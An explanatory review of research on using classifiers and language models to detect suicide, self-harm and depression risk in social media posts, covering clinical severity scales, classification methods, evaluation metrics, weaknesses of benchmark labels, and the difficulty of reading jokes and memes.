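# Can AI tell context and intent in social media posts about suicide, self-harm and depression well enough for clinical use?

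## What a post about suicide can mean, and how software classifies it

In automated detection of suicide risk on social media, computer scientists and mental health researchers build software that sorts posts by what they seem to show about suicide, self-harm or depression. The software is a classifier, a program that assigns a text to one of several categories, such as "genuine disclosure" or "joke". Platforms, charities and schools are interested in it because nobody can read everything that people post. Clinicians have a further reason to be interested, because many people keep suicidal thoughts to themselves. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only 46.3% of people who have such thoughts disclose them.

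People use the words for suicide and depression in many ways. Someone may write that a film left them depressed, or that a politician has committed political suicide. A classifier fit for clinical use, meaning one that could guide a decision about a particular person's care, would have to distinguish these uses from a disclosure. The disclosure would also have to be good evidence about the person who wrote it.

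### One sentence in six settings

Take the sentence "I want to die", and suppose that it turns up in six posts.

| Setting | Literal? | Whose words? | Whose experience? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes it late at night and means it | Yes | The poster's | The poster's | Now |
| A student writes it after calling a teacher "Mum" | No | The poster's | The poster's embarrassment | Now |
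| A fan posts it as a line from a song | Within the song, perhaps | The songwriter's | The singer's character's, and possibly the poster's | Unclear |
| Someone asks for advice because a friend texted it | Probably | The friend's | The friend's | Now or recently |
| A person recalls thinking it every morning ten years ago | Yes | The poster's | The poster's | In the past |
| A volunteer explains how to answer anyone who says it | Yes | An imagined speaker's | Nobody's in particular | Any time |

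The table doesn't show how seriously the person means the post, because the setting alone isn't enough to tell. Even the sincere post late at night could come from someone with a passing wish to be dead or from someone with a plan.

The answers to the other questions depend mostly on context, which is anything outside the post that bears on its meaning, including the conversation around it, any image, the user's earlier posts, the habits of the community and current events. A fan's followers recognise the four words as a lyric, but a stranger may not. To interpret the song, the friend's text and the volunteer's advice, a reader must also tell whether the poster is using the words to speak for themselves or mentioning someone else's words.

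People who process medical records met a version of this problem earlier. *ContextD*, a paper on Dutch clinical notes, describes an algorithm called ConText, which looks for a medical condition in a sentence and determines whether the writer denies it, whether it is recent, and whether it belongs to the patient or someone else. Unless a nearby trigger phrase indicates otherwise, ConText treats the condition as present, recent and the patient's own. These defaults are sensible for a doctor's note about one patient but poor for a social media post, where the writer may be joking, quoting song lyrics or talking about a cousin.

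Studies differ in how they categorize posts. *Multi-class machine classification of suicide-related communication on Twitter* (Burnap, Colombo and colleagues, 2017) used seven categories: possible suicidal intent, flippant use, campaigning, information or support, condolence, news of a suicide, and none of these. That scheme handles exaggeration and news well enough but has no separate category for a friend's crisis or for a memory. *Detecting Potentially Harmful and Protective Suicide-Related Content on Twitter* (Metzler, Baginski and colleagues, 2022) used twelve categories and separated stories of suffering from stories of coping, but it put first-person and third-person accounts of suicidal thoughts into one category. This suited a study of how such content affects readers, but it merges two cases that call for different responses from anyone trying to find the person at risk.

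The six settings describe a post's apparent purpose, and more than one can apply at once. A person may post a lyric because it fits how they feel, or make a dark joke to tell friends something true.

### From a wish to be dead to an attempt

How seriously someone means it is the question that clinicians have worked hardest to make precise. The most widely used vocabulary comes from the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), which researchers at Columbia, Pennsylvania and Pittsburgh first developed for a study of adolescents with depression. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) reproduces the definitions for its staff. Suicidal ideation, the general term for thoughts of being dead or of ending one's life, has five levels in CHOP's *Definition of Types of Suicidal Ideation and Behavior*, here from least to most severe:

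1. a wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up;
2. general thoughts of ending one's life, with no method, intent or plan;
3. thoughts that include a method, without a plan and without intent to act;
4. thoughts with some intent to act, but no specific plan;
5. a plan with its details at least partly worked out, and some intent to carry it out.

The scale treats behaviour separately. Preparatory acts are steps towards an attempt that go beyond words or thoughts. An attempt is aborted if the person begins to take steps and then stops themselves, and interrupted if an outside circumstance stops them. An actual attempt is a potentially self-injurious act with at least some wish to die, whether or not it causes injury. Non-suicidal self-injury is deliberate damage to one's own body without conscious suicidal intent. The broader term self-harm covers deliberate self-injury or self-poisoning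 with or without a wish to die, so a post about self-harm does not by itself show that the writer is suicidal.

Taken literally, "I want to die" expresses level 1 of the five levels of suicidal ideation in the C-SSRS, but the writer could be at any of them. An interviewer using the C-SSRS asks questions to find out which. The Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool* describes a short series of plain questions in which each answer determines what the interviewer asks next. The interviewer also notes how recent the thought or act was. A classifier usually has only what the person chose to write, without answers to such questions.

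Researchers nevertheless use the levels to label posts. *FigSIM* (Chen, Carrotte and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,049 memes about suicide, uses six labels adapted from the scale: none, wish to be dead, ideation, planning, attempt and death. It has no separate label for intent. Two annotators, one from psychology and one from computing, agreed on the severity labels with a kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is respectable agreement about what a meme depicts, but a "planning" label does not mean that a clinician has found a person with a plan.

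Clinical studies also define terms differently. Hughes and Pitman (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, found that some authors count suicidal thoughts as "suicidal behaviour" while others do not, and that "suicidality" only sometimes includes deaths. Two classifiers for "suicidality" may therefore detect different things.

### Why intent is hard to read from text

Suicidal intent means some degree of wish or resolve to act on suicidal thoughts. In the C-SSRS definition of an attempt, intent "does not have to be 100%", and many people in a crisis want both to die and to live. *Ambivalence model of suicidality [ABS-model]* (Teismann, Britton and Forkmann, 2024) places this conflict at the centre of the suicidal process. It cites a survey in which 94% of suicidal people reported having had an internal debate about whether to live, and a study in which half of those who had attempted suicide were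 still ambivalent during the attempt. The researchers acknowledge that good empirical work on ambivalence is scarce. Still, if the model is roughly right, a label that sorts people into "intends" and "does not intend" is too simple, whatever software applies it.

Suicidal intent can also change within hours. For *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking* (2023), Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues followed 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the previous week. Over 42 days, the participants completed 20,255 sets of questions on their phones, sometimes several hours apart and sometimes every ten minutes within an hour. They rated their desire to kill themselves and their intent to do so separately, each from 0 to 10. Periods of elevated desire or intent lasted one to three hours on average, and those of elevated intent were shorter. A person's current intent helped predict their later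 intent for only two to three hours, compared with about 20 hours for desire.

The estimates depended heavily on how often the researchers asked. Severe suicidal desire seemed to last 9.5 hours when questions were hours apart, but 1.4 hours when they were ten minutes apart. Posts arrive far less regularly than either set of questions, so they are likely to miss the peaks, and by the time anyone reacts, the state that prompted a post may have passed or returned. These participants had long histories of suicidal thoughts, and about two-thirds had attempted suicide, so the durations may not hold for everyone who posts about suicide. *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation* supports the general finding of rapid change, citing a study of 54 people with a recent attempt in which about a third of ratings differed from the previous one by at least one standard deviation.

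Some people post nothing about suicide before they attempt it. Teismann and colleagues cite a study in which 17% of those who had attempted suicide reported neither earlier suicidal thoughts nor a plan. Clinicians can also be unsure of a person's intent, even with the patient in front of them. Emergency staff in the Australian state of Victoria can record self-harm as a suicide attempt, as non-suicidal self-injury, or as self-harm whose suicidal intent they cannot determine, according to *Comparison of the Victorian emergency minimum dataset (VEMD) human intent coding descriptor*.

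A post is indirect evidence of intent because information can be lost at each step between the person's state of mind and a reader's interpretation. The person decides whether to write and chooses words with an audience in mind, and a reader interprets those words later.

### How a classifier reaches a label

The simplest classifier is a keyword filter, which flags every post that contains a word or phrase from a list. Burnap and colleagues built their list with unusual care. Annotators read posts from forums, blogs and Tumblr and judged whether each writer was suicidal. The researchers ranked the phrases typical of the "yes" posts, and two experienced suicide researchers cut these to 62 terms. In six weeks the terms matched over four million tweets. People then labeled 1,000 tweets, four-fifths of them from this collection and the rest from a search for the names of people whose suicides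 the media had reported. Of the 816 tweets on which annotators agreed well, only 13% showed possible suicidal intent, and 30% were flippant. The unfiltered tweets were probably more ambiguous, since the researchers had dropped those that people found hard to classify.

To reduce false matches, Metzler and colleagues excluded tweets that contained the title of a superhero film, the name of an album or the phrase "political suicide". Such lists need constant upkeep because new films and albums keep coming out. More sophisticated ConText-style rules check whether a statement is negated, when it applies and whom it is about. *Applying Natural Language Processing to Textual Data From Clinical Data Warehouses*, a review of software for medical records, reports good results for these rules, but also that they depend on handmade vocabularies and often need adapting to each new use.

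A fine-tuned language model learns from labelled examples instead. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text; BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known of the kind that researchers fine-tune for this work. Shimgekar and colleagues describe the usual sequence:

1. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and cuts off anything beyond 512 of them.
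2. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and adjusts that list according to the other tokens in the text. The numbers for "die" thus come out differently in "I want to die" and in "these shoes are to die for".
3. The network condenses the whole text into one list of 1,024 numbers.
4. A final layer converts that list into a score for each label, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

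With two labels, where $z_1$ is the score for "disclosure" and $z_0$ the score for "other", softmax gives

$$P(\text{disclosure}) = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_0}+e^{z_1}}$$

so scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give a probability of about 0.82. During training the program compares this probability with the label that a human gave. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label: about 0.20 if the post really was a disclosure, and about 1.70 if it was not. The program then changes the network's internal weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over the whole set of examples many times. Finally someone picks a threshold, say 0.5, above which the program flags the post.

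Taking surrounding words into account improves classification. Metzler and colleagues found that BERT and a similar model clearly outperformed a program that used only word frequencies. But these models still receive only the text that engineers supply. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) defines the task as finding the probability of a label given a sequence of words, which includes no information about the writer, the thread or the date unless someone adds it to the sequence.

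The model also learns to predict whatever the labels record. In the study by Shimgekar and colleagues, a positive label meant that the user later posted in r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. Their model therefore estimates the chance that a user will post there. Its data included no diagnoses or answers to a clinician's questions.

The newer approach, called prompting, is to give a large language model written instructions without changing its weights. *X-pressing Intimacy* (Pal, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used prompting with Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to rate how intimate people's posts about their mental health were. The prompt contained the definitions from the researchers' codebook, the post, and 20 labelled examples with similar vocabulary, which the program picked from a pool of 300. The model then gave the post one of three labels. It matched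 the human label on 36 of the 40 posts held back for testing (90%), though with so few posts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 96%.

Prompting makes it easy to ask a model directly to make the distinctions in the six settings, or to include the earlier conversation. The result depends on the wording of the instructions, the examples, and how the posts were collected. Pal and colleagues searched Twitter for 40 phrases, some in the past tense to include memories, and they caution that a matching post is not necessarily a literal disclosure.

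### Counting the errors

Suppose that people have carefully labelled 1,000 posts, of which 100 are genuine disclosures of current suicidal thoughts, and that a classifier produces these (invented) results:

| | Genuine disclosure | Anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 |

- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the classifier finds: 80 of 100, or 80%.
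- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it rightly leaves alone: 855 of 900, or 95%.
- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged posts that are true cases: 80 of 125, or 64%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.71. It is low whenever either of them is low.

Accuracy would be 93.5%, but a program that never flags anything would score 90%. Macro-F1, which averages the F1 of each category with equal weight, would be 0.84. This is well above the 0.71 for the category that matters because F1 for the "anything else" posts is 0.96.

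All these figures are for one threshold. A lower threshold would catch some of the 20 missed disclosures but add false alarms. AUC doesn't depend on choosing one threshold. It is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, with 0.5 as chance level. A high AUC shows that the ranking is good, but there may still be no threshold that gives a tolerable mix of misses and false alarms. Another problem is that precision falls as true cases become rarer, even if recall and specificity stay the same.

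### Three separate questions

All of these measures compare the classifier with a label, so what a score means depends on what the label was. If annotators labeled the posts by reading them, the study tests whether the classifier puts each post in the right category. A high score then means that the software classifies posts much as the annotators did, including where they were wrong.

Judging whether a post reveals the person's state takes evidence from outside the post, such as an interview, a questionnaire or a medical record. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) tested language models against questionnaires. Eighty adolescents, all with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts or behaviour, donated their private Instagram messages, about 2.41 million in total, and filled in eight questionnaires about their social and online lives. Ten models then tried to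 predict the answers from the messages. They did better on things that leave visible traces, such as hostile treatment by peers, than on how supported the adolescents felt. When friends had written kind messages, the models often inferred that the adolescent felt supported, even where the adolescent had reported otherwise. None of the questionnaires measured suicidal intent, but models are likely to have at least as much trouble inferring it, since intent is private and may last only an hour or two.

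A classifier has clinical utility if people fare better, or clinicians decide better, with it than without it. A correct alert may not help if it reaches a counsellor who has no way to contact the user, or arrives after the crisis has passed. It may also lead to a frightening visit that teaches the person to stop posting. A classifier that often misjudges intent could still do some good if it only prompts a kind message, which does little harm when the classifier is wrong. Establishing clinical utility therefore requires comparing what happens to people with and without the classifier.

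## Benchmarks of labelled posts

Most researchers in this field test a classifier on a benchmark, a fixed collection of labelled posts. They train the classifier on most of the collection, often 80% or 90%, and keep the rest back. Then they count how often the classifier's labels for the held-back posts match the existing ones. The classifier has never seen these posts, so it can't score well by memorising answers. But if the researchers gathered or labelled the collection in a way that makes the task too easy, the held-back posts have the same flaw, and the score won't reveal it.

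Much therefore depends on where the labels come from. *Mental Health Risk Detection From Social Media Text Data* (He, He and Liu, 2026) reviewed 136 journal articles, published from January 2021 onwards, that used machine learning to detect mental health risk in social media text. In 104 (76.5%), the labels came from the forum someone posted in, a keyword, a hashtag or a user's description of themselves. Another 19 (14.0%) combined automatic labelling with human checks. Only seven used questionnaires, and six used clinical or service records. The review left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work, so the shares for the whole field may differ.

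### Labels from forums

The easiest way to label posts is by the forum they came from, as in a popular collection called Suicide and Depression Detection (SDD). *Rethinking Suicidal Ideation Detection* (Dzafic, Kavut and Bayram, 2025) examined a version with 116,037 posts from r/SuicideWatch, all labelled "suicide", and the same number from r/teenagers, a general chat forum, all labelled "non-suicide". No annotator checked any of the posts. Published classifiers reach an F1 of about 0.95 to 0.97 on this collection.

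A classifier can get such a score without understanding suicidal thinking. People go to one forum to write about a crisis and to the other to chat, so the topic of a post is nearly enough to label it correctly. Length is a further clue, since the suicide posts average 202 words and the others 61. Few of the posts are likely to require the distinctions that matter in practice, such as whether "I want to die" is a lyric, a joke or a disclosure.

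The forum label is also wrong for some users. SuicideWatch is open to people who are worried about someone else as well as people with suicidal thoughts. For *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* (Shing, Nair and colleagues, 2018), four experts read what 245 users had posted there. Their combined judgement was that 36 users showed no risk and 50 showed low risk. The forum label would mark all 86 of them, 35% of the total, as suicidal.

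Scores are lower when the forums are more alike. Ezerceli and Dehkharghani (2024), in *Mental Disorder and Suicidal Ideation Detection From Social Media*, reported an F1 of 0.68 on SWMH, a collection of 54,412 posts from r/SuicideWatch and four other forums where people discuss depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder or things they need to confide. According to Dzafic and colleagues, the same work reached 0.97 on SDD. The gap is partly because SWMH has five labels and SDD has two, but the overlap in subject matter between SWMH's forums probably accounts for much of it.

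### Moving a classifier to another collection

Dzafic and colleagues tested whether classifiers that score high on one dataset also score high on others. They downloaded two suicide classifiers from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. One was SENTINET, and the other was built on the language model RoBERTa and had about 30,500 downloads. The researchers ran both, with no further training, on SDD, SWMH and a third Reddit collection named after the C-SSRS. For that collection, four practising psychiatrists had sorted 500 people who had posted in r/SuicideWatch into five categories based on the scale. The researchers merged these categories into suicidal and non-suicidal.

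| Collection | What the labels separate | SENTINET: F1, AUC | RoBERTa model: F1, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDD | Suicide forum from teenagers' forum | 0.97, 0.995 | 0.97, 0.995 |
| SWMH | Suicide forum from four other support forums | 0.45, 0.82 | 0.60, 0.81 |
| C-SSRS collection | Psychiatrists' suicidal and non-suicidal categories | 0.55, 0.57 | 0.16, 0.56 |

Both classifiers were almost perfect on SDD and barely better than chance on the psychiatrists' labels, even though SENTINET's training data included the C-SSRS collection. Dzafic and colleagues conclude that studies based on forum labels should not claim to detect suicidal ideation, and that they instead offer "source attribution", meaning that the software recognises which forum a post came from. The scores fit that explanation, but the researchers did not test it more directly by removing the phrases typical of each forum and checking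 whether the scores fell sharply.

The results for SWMH are harder to interpret. Both models flagged many posts from the depression forum as suicidal, and the researchers had to count these as errors because only SuicideWatch posts had the suicidal label. But people also write about suicidal thoughts in a depression forum, so the models may have correctly flagged some posts that were mislabelled.

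The comparison with psychiatrists is weaker evidence than it looks. The five categories add up to exactly 500 people, so each person appears to have one label, which is applied to all of their posts (about 18 each). Someone whom the psychiatrists placed in the "attempt" category may also have written a routine reply to a stranger. A classifier that reads one post at a time would label that reply harmless, and the benchmark would count this as a miss. The F1 of 0.16 is probably for suicidal posts alone, although the paper describes it as a macro-F1, because labelling every post non-suicidal would give a macro-F1 of about 0.30. The AUCs don't depend on which F1 was reported, and they are close to chance for both models. Classifiers that other researchers trained on this collection's five categories have reached F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.79, so a model can learn something from the psychiatrists'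 labels.

### Labels from what people say about themselves

Since 2014, researchers have also built collections by searching for users who write that a doctor has diagnosed them with depression or another condition. They remove obvious jokes by hand, such as a sports fan's "diagnosis" after a run of defeats. The labels are based on public claims that nobody can check, and people in the comparison group may have the same condition without having mentioned it.

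The choice of comparison group can make this method more demanding. A widely used depression collection from eRisk, a series of competitions on early detection, began with 892 Reddit users, 137 of whom had clearly stated a diagnosis. Bleuze, Fort and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, note that some of the other 755 had posted in a depression forum without stating a diagnosis. A classifier that only recognises depression as a topic will wrongly flag those users and score lower. But its designers count people who say they think they are depressed as non-cases, so the collection's labels are a poor guide to who is unwell.

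### Labels from readers

The meaning of a human-assigned label depends on the question the labellers answered. In *Detecting suicidality on Twitter*, O'Dea, Wan and colleagues (2015) asked how concerned a reader would be to see a tweet from someone in their own network. They randomly selected 2,000 tweets from 14,701 that matched a list of suicide-related phrases, collected over about two months in 2014. A mental health researcher and a computer scientist coded each tweet as "strongly concerning", "possibly concerning" or "safe to ignore", and another mental health researcher settled disagreements. Excluding unusable tweets, 14% were strongly concerning, 57% possibly concerning and 29% safe to ignore. Coders chose "possibly concerning" when in doubt, so that category includes both mildly worrying tweets and tweets whose meaning was unclear.

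The two coders chose the same label for 74% of the tweets. That sounds high, but two people who handed out the labels at random in those proportions would also agree fairly often. Kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is about $0.14^2 + 0.57^2 + 0.29^2 = 0.43$, which gives a kappa of about 0.54, and O'Dea and colleagues reported 0.55. The coders achieved a little over half of the agreement possible beyond chance. They had already revised their instructions twice, once because two categories were too few and once because the rules did not allow for song lyrics and slang. All of them still found the task difficult, and they wanted to see images, earlier tweets and replies.

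The team then used word frequencies to train a support vector machine, a method that looks for the boundary that best separates groups of examples. Of the tweets the classifier labelled strongly concerning, 80% had been given that label by the coders. This is its precision, but it could be mistaken for recall because, according to the paper's abstract, the classifier "correctly identified 80%" of strongly concerning tweets. Its recall was 53%, so it missed nearly half of the tweets that had worried the coders most. Of the tweets it marked safe to ignore, the coders had put a quarter in a higher category. These figures are rough because they come from about 180 held-back tweets, of which only around 26 would have been strongly concerning. O'Dea and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know whether any of the people who wrote the tweets were at risk.

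### Experts and crowd workers

Shing and colleagues took a more clinical approach and had four experts rate how likely Reddit users were to attempt suicide. The levels were no risk, low risk, moderate risk (a genuine possibility of an attempt) and severe risk (a high risk of an attempt in the near future). The experts included a suicide prevention coordinator for the US veterans' health system and a clinician from a children's emergency psychiatry department. Two of the four worked from detailed instructions that listed thoughts, feelings, practical preparations and life circumstances to look for. The other two received only the definitions of the levels and relied on their training.

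The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does and can handle any number of annotators. Alpha averaged 0.81 across pairs of experts, just above the conventional threshold of 0.8 for reliable data. The pair with detailed instructions agreed more closely (0.84) than the pair without them (0.77). Crowd workers recruited online reached only 0.55, even with the detailed instructions.

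The crowd workers mostly erred towards caution. They rated 26 of the 50 users whom the experts considered low-risk as moderate or severe, and 51 of the 115 moderate-risk users as severe. But they rated 10 of the 44 severe-risk users too low. Shing and colleagues argue that false alarms are better than missed cases when someone will review each flagged user, which is reasonable as long as the reviewers can keep up.

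Annotators were told never to lower a rating. If a user wrote that they were going to end their life and later wrote that they had decided against it, the severe rating stood. This rule makes it easier for the experts to agree, but it means the label records the worst moment in a person's posts. Suicidal intent often lasts only a few hours, so a clinician may learn little from the label about how the person is now.

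The first automatic classifiers did poorly. Shing and colleagues trained a support vector machine on the crowd workers' labels for 620 users and tested it on the 245 users whom the experts had rated. Measured against the experts' ratings, the model reached a macro-F1 of 0.46, and the crowd workers' own labels reached 0.50. The model was already close to the crowd workers' score, so a more powerful model trained on the same labels might not have done much better.

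In *CLPsych 2019 Shared Task* (Zirikly, Resnik and colleagues, 2019), 15 teams competed to predict the four levels using this collection. Two of the three tasks concerned people who had posted in r/SuicideWatch. The third gave teams only a user's everyday posts from elsewhere on Reddit, which is closer to the task a platform would face in finding someone who has not yet asked for help. Shing and colleagues had tried a similar task with posts from the week before a user's first appearance in r/SuicideWatch, and got an F1 of about 0.65 on roughly equal numbers of such users and others. But they counted anyone who went on to post in the forum as a positive case, including people with no suicidal thoughts of their own.

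### A new corpus in Turkish

The researchers who tested the ready-made English classifiers wanted to build a Turkish collection and needed to know which English methods to trust. They gathered 7,874 posts under six suicide-related headings on Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish site where users write entries under shared headings. Two of the researchers sorted each post into one of four categories: suicidal ideation, ideation mixed with discouragement of suicide, opposition to suicide, and anything else.

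The two researchers agreed on only 54% of the posts. If each used the four labels about as often as they appear in the finished corpus, this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.35. They agreed on whether a post contained suicidal ideation at all in 83% of cases, so most of their disagreements were about finer distinctions. An expert labelled the 1,335 posts on which they disagreed, and in 231 of them chose a label that neither researcher had picked.

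For the 2,305 posts where the annotators' disagreement did not affect the yes-or-no answer, Dzafic and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Gemini to break the tie, and accepted a model's label if it matched one of the human labels. They gave the remaining 380 posts one of the two human labels at random, which they describe as introducing a little harmless noise. They also call the finished corpus a gold standard, which overstates the reliability of labels that two annotators disagreed on almost half the time.

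About 69% of the posts were ultimately labelled as containing suicidal ideation, a very high share for a public discussion site, even under headings about suicide. One heading is about whether people would rather never have existed and another is about understanding people who die by suicide, so the label may sometimes reflect the writer's attitude to suicide rather than a wish to die.

The team ran four general sentiment and emotion models on the corpus, and none separated the suicidal posts from the others. The team attributes this to the models. These models sort text by mood and had no training on suicide, so their failure is only weak evidence of how a Turkish suicide classifier would do.

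### Unseen posts and ambiguous categories

*AI as the Interpreter for Identifying Root Causes and Emotional Themes* (Saima R, Ahmed and O'Connor, 2026) compared two kinds of software with human raters on the same Reddit posts, taken from forums on anxiety, depression, loneliness, suicide and general mental health. The labels recorded the apparent main cause of the writer's distress, which could be drugs and alcohol, early life, personality, or trauma and stress. The study tests the interpretation of long, personal posts that can be read in several ways, but it doesn't measure the detection of suicide risk.

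The researchers used 800 posts, 200 for each cause, to train a classifier with AutoML, a Google service that selects and trains a model automatically, and to fine-tune PaLM 2, a large language model that Google released in 2023. They had left out posts in which several causes competed. This made the labels clearer, and human annotators agreed on them with a kappa of 0.87, but it also removed the cases that a reader of ordinary posts would find hardest. Burnap and colleagues similarly dropped tweets that annotators disputed.

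AutoML had an F1 of 0.86 on posts held back from the 800. The researchers then tested AutoML and PaLM 2 on 50 posts from outside that set, using the majority label from three people (a domain expert, a trained annotator and a layperson) as the right answer. AutoML matched the majority label on 34 posts (68%) and PaLM 2 on 40 (80%). With only 50 posts, the true rates could plausibly be from 54% to 79% for AutoML and from 67% to 89% for PaLM 2, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

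| Main cause, according to the raters | Posts | AutoML correct | PaLM 2 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and alcohol | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Early life | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Trauma and stress | 18 | 11 | 16 |
| Personality | 15 | 8 | 8 |

Both systems did best on categories where writers tend to name the cause outright, such as drinking or drug use, and each got only about half of the "personality" posts right. The human raters had trouble with the same distinctions. For a post about years of low mood that began during a pregnancy, two raters chose trauma and stress and the third chose personality. PaLM 2 also chose personality, so its answer was marked wrong. Its agreement with the individual raters (kappa 0.70 to 0.76) was about the same as their agreement with one another (0.68 to 0.78). When a system agrees with people as well as they agree with one another, a benchmark with one right answer per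 post can't show whether a better system outperforms them.

R and colleagues suggest that PaLM 2 took more account of the whole story, while AutoML relied on single words. When a school pupil wrote about exam pressure and suicidal thoughts, all three raters and PaLM 2 chose trauma and stress, but AutoML chose early life, perhaps because of the words about school. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the researchers drew it from a few posts they had selected, and they had limited PaLM 2 to two tokens of output, so it gave labels without reasons.

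PaLM 2 is also old by now, and newer models would probably do better. Published research lags well behind these models. Of the 201 studies Bleuze and colleagues reviewed, 124 used BERT and only 10 used GPT-4.

### From a good score to a useful tool

Bleuze and colleagues examined how far researchers had considered the gap between benchmarks and clinical use. They reviewed 201 studies from 2019 to 2024 that used language models, broadly defined to include BERT, to detect mental health conditions in text. Two-thirds used posts from social media or forums. Only 17 of the 201 stated that trained clinicians had provided the labels, and 137 used their own method of identifying a condition or did not explain their method.

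The reviewers divided the development of such a system into five steps: choosing the problem, collecting data, defining the outcome, building the model, and planning for what happens after release. They then recorded every remark in the studies about bias or clinical usefulness. At least one appeared in 164 studies, but only 41 (20.4% of all those reviewed) had remarks about three or more of the steps, and five had remarks about all of them. Remarks about data collection appeared in 107 studies, often as a concern about having too few examples of one category, and remarks about what happens after release appeared in 31.

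This count is lenient because a passing mention was enough. One reviewer did the extraction. The reviewers found no description of a rigorous test in a realistic clinical setting. To their knowledge, none of the systems was in use in routine mental health care.

*Assessing the Representation of Suicidal Ideation in Social Media Datasets* (Kavut, Dzafic and Bayram, 2026) compared several collections of English and Turkish posts with genuine suicide notes. Posts that experts had labelled as suicidal overlapped only slightly with the notes in wording, and automatically labelled posts differed much more. This is further evidence against automatic labels, but it doesn't show that the experts were wrong. A note is a farewell, usually to people the writer knows, and most people who post about suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide. The researchers suggest that posts and notes may reflect different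 stages or forms of suicidal thinking.

Shing and colleagues make the best case for benchmarks with expert labels. They point out that much of psychiatric diagnosis is pattern recognition by clinicians, with no blood test or scan to confirm it, so a program that reproduced expert judgement well could be valuable even if nobody had shown that it predicts suicide. This is convincing for some purposes. A forum moderator with hundreds of new posts to read would benefit from a program that sorts them roughly as an expert would, because the moderator still reads the posts and can reply to the people who wrote them.

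The argument is weaker when a score is used to guide an individual patient's care. The four experts could not question the people they rated, as a clinician would. Shing and colleagues had no health records, questionnaires or later outcomes for the 245 users, so they could not check whether the people rated at severe risk were in more danger than the others.

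## Tests on jokes, exaggeration and figurative language

Exaggeration can make a harmless post look like a crisis, and irony can hide distress. *Self-Harm and Suicide-Related Content on TikTok*, an analysis of the themes in such videos, describes a video whose caption, with a smiley face, promised the person's reasons for still being alive. A blank black screen followed. The caption alone is cheerful, but the empty screen suggests that the person has no reasons.

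Datasets that label posts by the forum they came from barely test whether AI can recognise jokes, exaggeration or figurative language. A few researchers have built tests around humour, but the headline scores make their results look easier to interpret than they are.

### People at risk also joke

People who are harming themselves also joke about suicide, so a classifier can't safely ignore humorous posts. In *Visual content and thematic analyses of images shared on social media*, Bye, Trevillion and colleagues (2026) followed 362 patients aged 13 to 25 from a mental health service in south London. The patients donated their social media data and answered monthly questionnaires, and the researchers also had access to their health records. Over six months, 122 of the patients harmed themselves at least once. For 20 of these, the researchers had images posted on the day of an episode or in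 the week before or after it.

Only four of the 99 images referred to self-harm or suicidal thoughts, all in words. Nine images were humorous, and humour was most common in the week before an episode. After one episode, a patient joked about deserving an acting award for hiding a recent crisis. Fifty-four images had a positive emotional tone and 26 a negative one.

The study shows that a funny or cheerful image is poor evidence that someone is safe. It does not show that joking is a warning sign, because nine images are far too few and the researchers did not compare these patients with others who had not harmed themselves.

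*Do humour styles moderate the association between hopelessness and suicide ideation?* cites a study of college students in which joking at their own expense partly accounted for the link between brooding and suicidal thoughts. The joking could worsen the thoughts or just accompany them. Some people also use humour to cope, and *Mental health memes* cites a survey in which 47% of college students said they engaged with internet memes to relieve psychiatric symptoms.

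### Sorting posts by mood

Software that labels emotions might help tell jokes from disclosures if jokes sound happy and disclosures sound sad. Schoene, Ramachandranpillai and colleagues (2024) tried this approach in *All Models are Wrong, But Some are Deadly*, using three small BERT-type language models. Annotators had given each of 3,977 tweets one emotion label and one content label, marking 443 as expressing the writer's own suicidality and 165 as humorous.

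The models agreed with the annotators less often than chance would predict, with kappas between -0.05 and -0.13. Each tended to assign the same few emotions whatever the tweet was about. Two models assigned "surprise" to a tweet in which the writer wished to die, and the third assigned "joy".

The comparison was partly unfair because the annotators labelled 1,576 tweets (40%) "neutral", a label two of the models did not have. The third model had it and still scored -0.09. All three models are now old, so their failure is weak evidence about current ones. But using emotion to identify suicidal tweets has a problem that better software would not remove. "Neutral" was among the most common labels the annotators gave even to tweets about the writer's own suicidality, so a more accurate model would still label many of them neutral.

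### Recognising a suicide meme

Memes are hard to interpret because the joke often depends on the image and caption together. Chen, Robinson and Conway (2025), in *What Do You Meme?*, collected 1,967 memes from r/SuicideMeme, a Reddit forum for memes about suicide, and 2,380 from r/memes, a general forum. They measured 26 features, such as the number of faces, the sharpness of the image and the share of sad or angry words. A classifier using the visual and textual features together distinguished the two groups with 80% accuracy.

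About 65% of the model's errors were suicide memes that it missed, typically metaphorical or indirect ones. The ordinary memes that it wrongly flagged often mentioned death or expressed feelings associated with depression.

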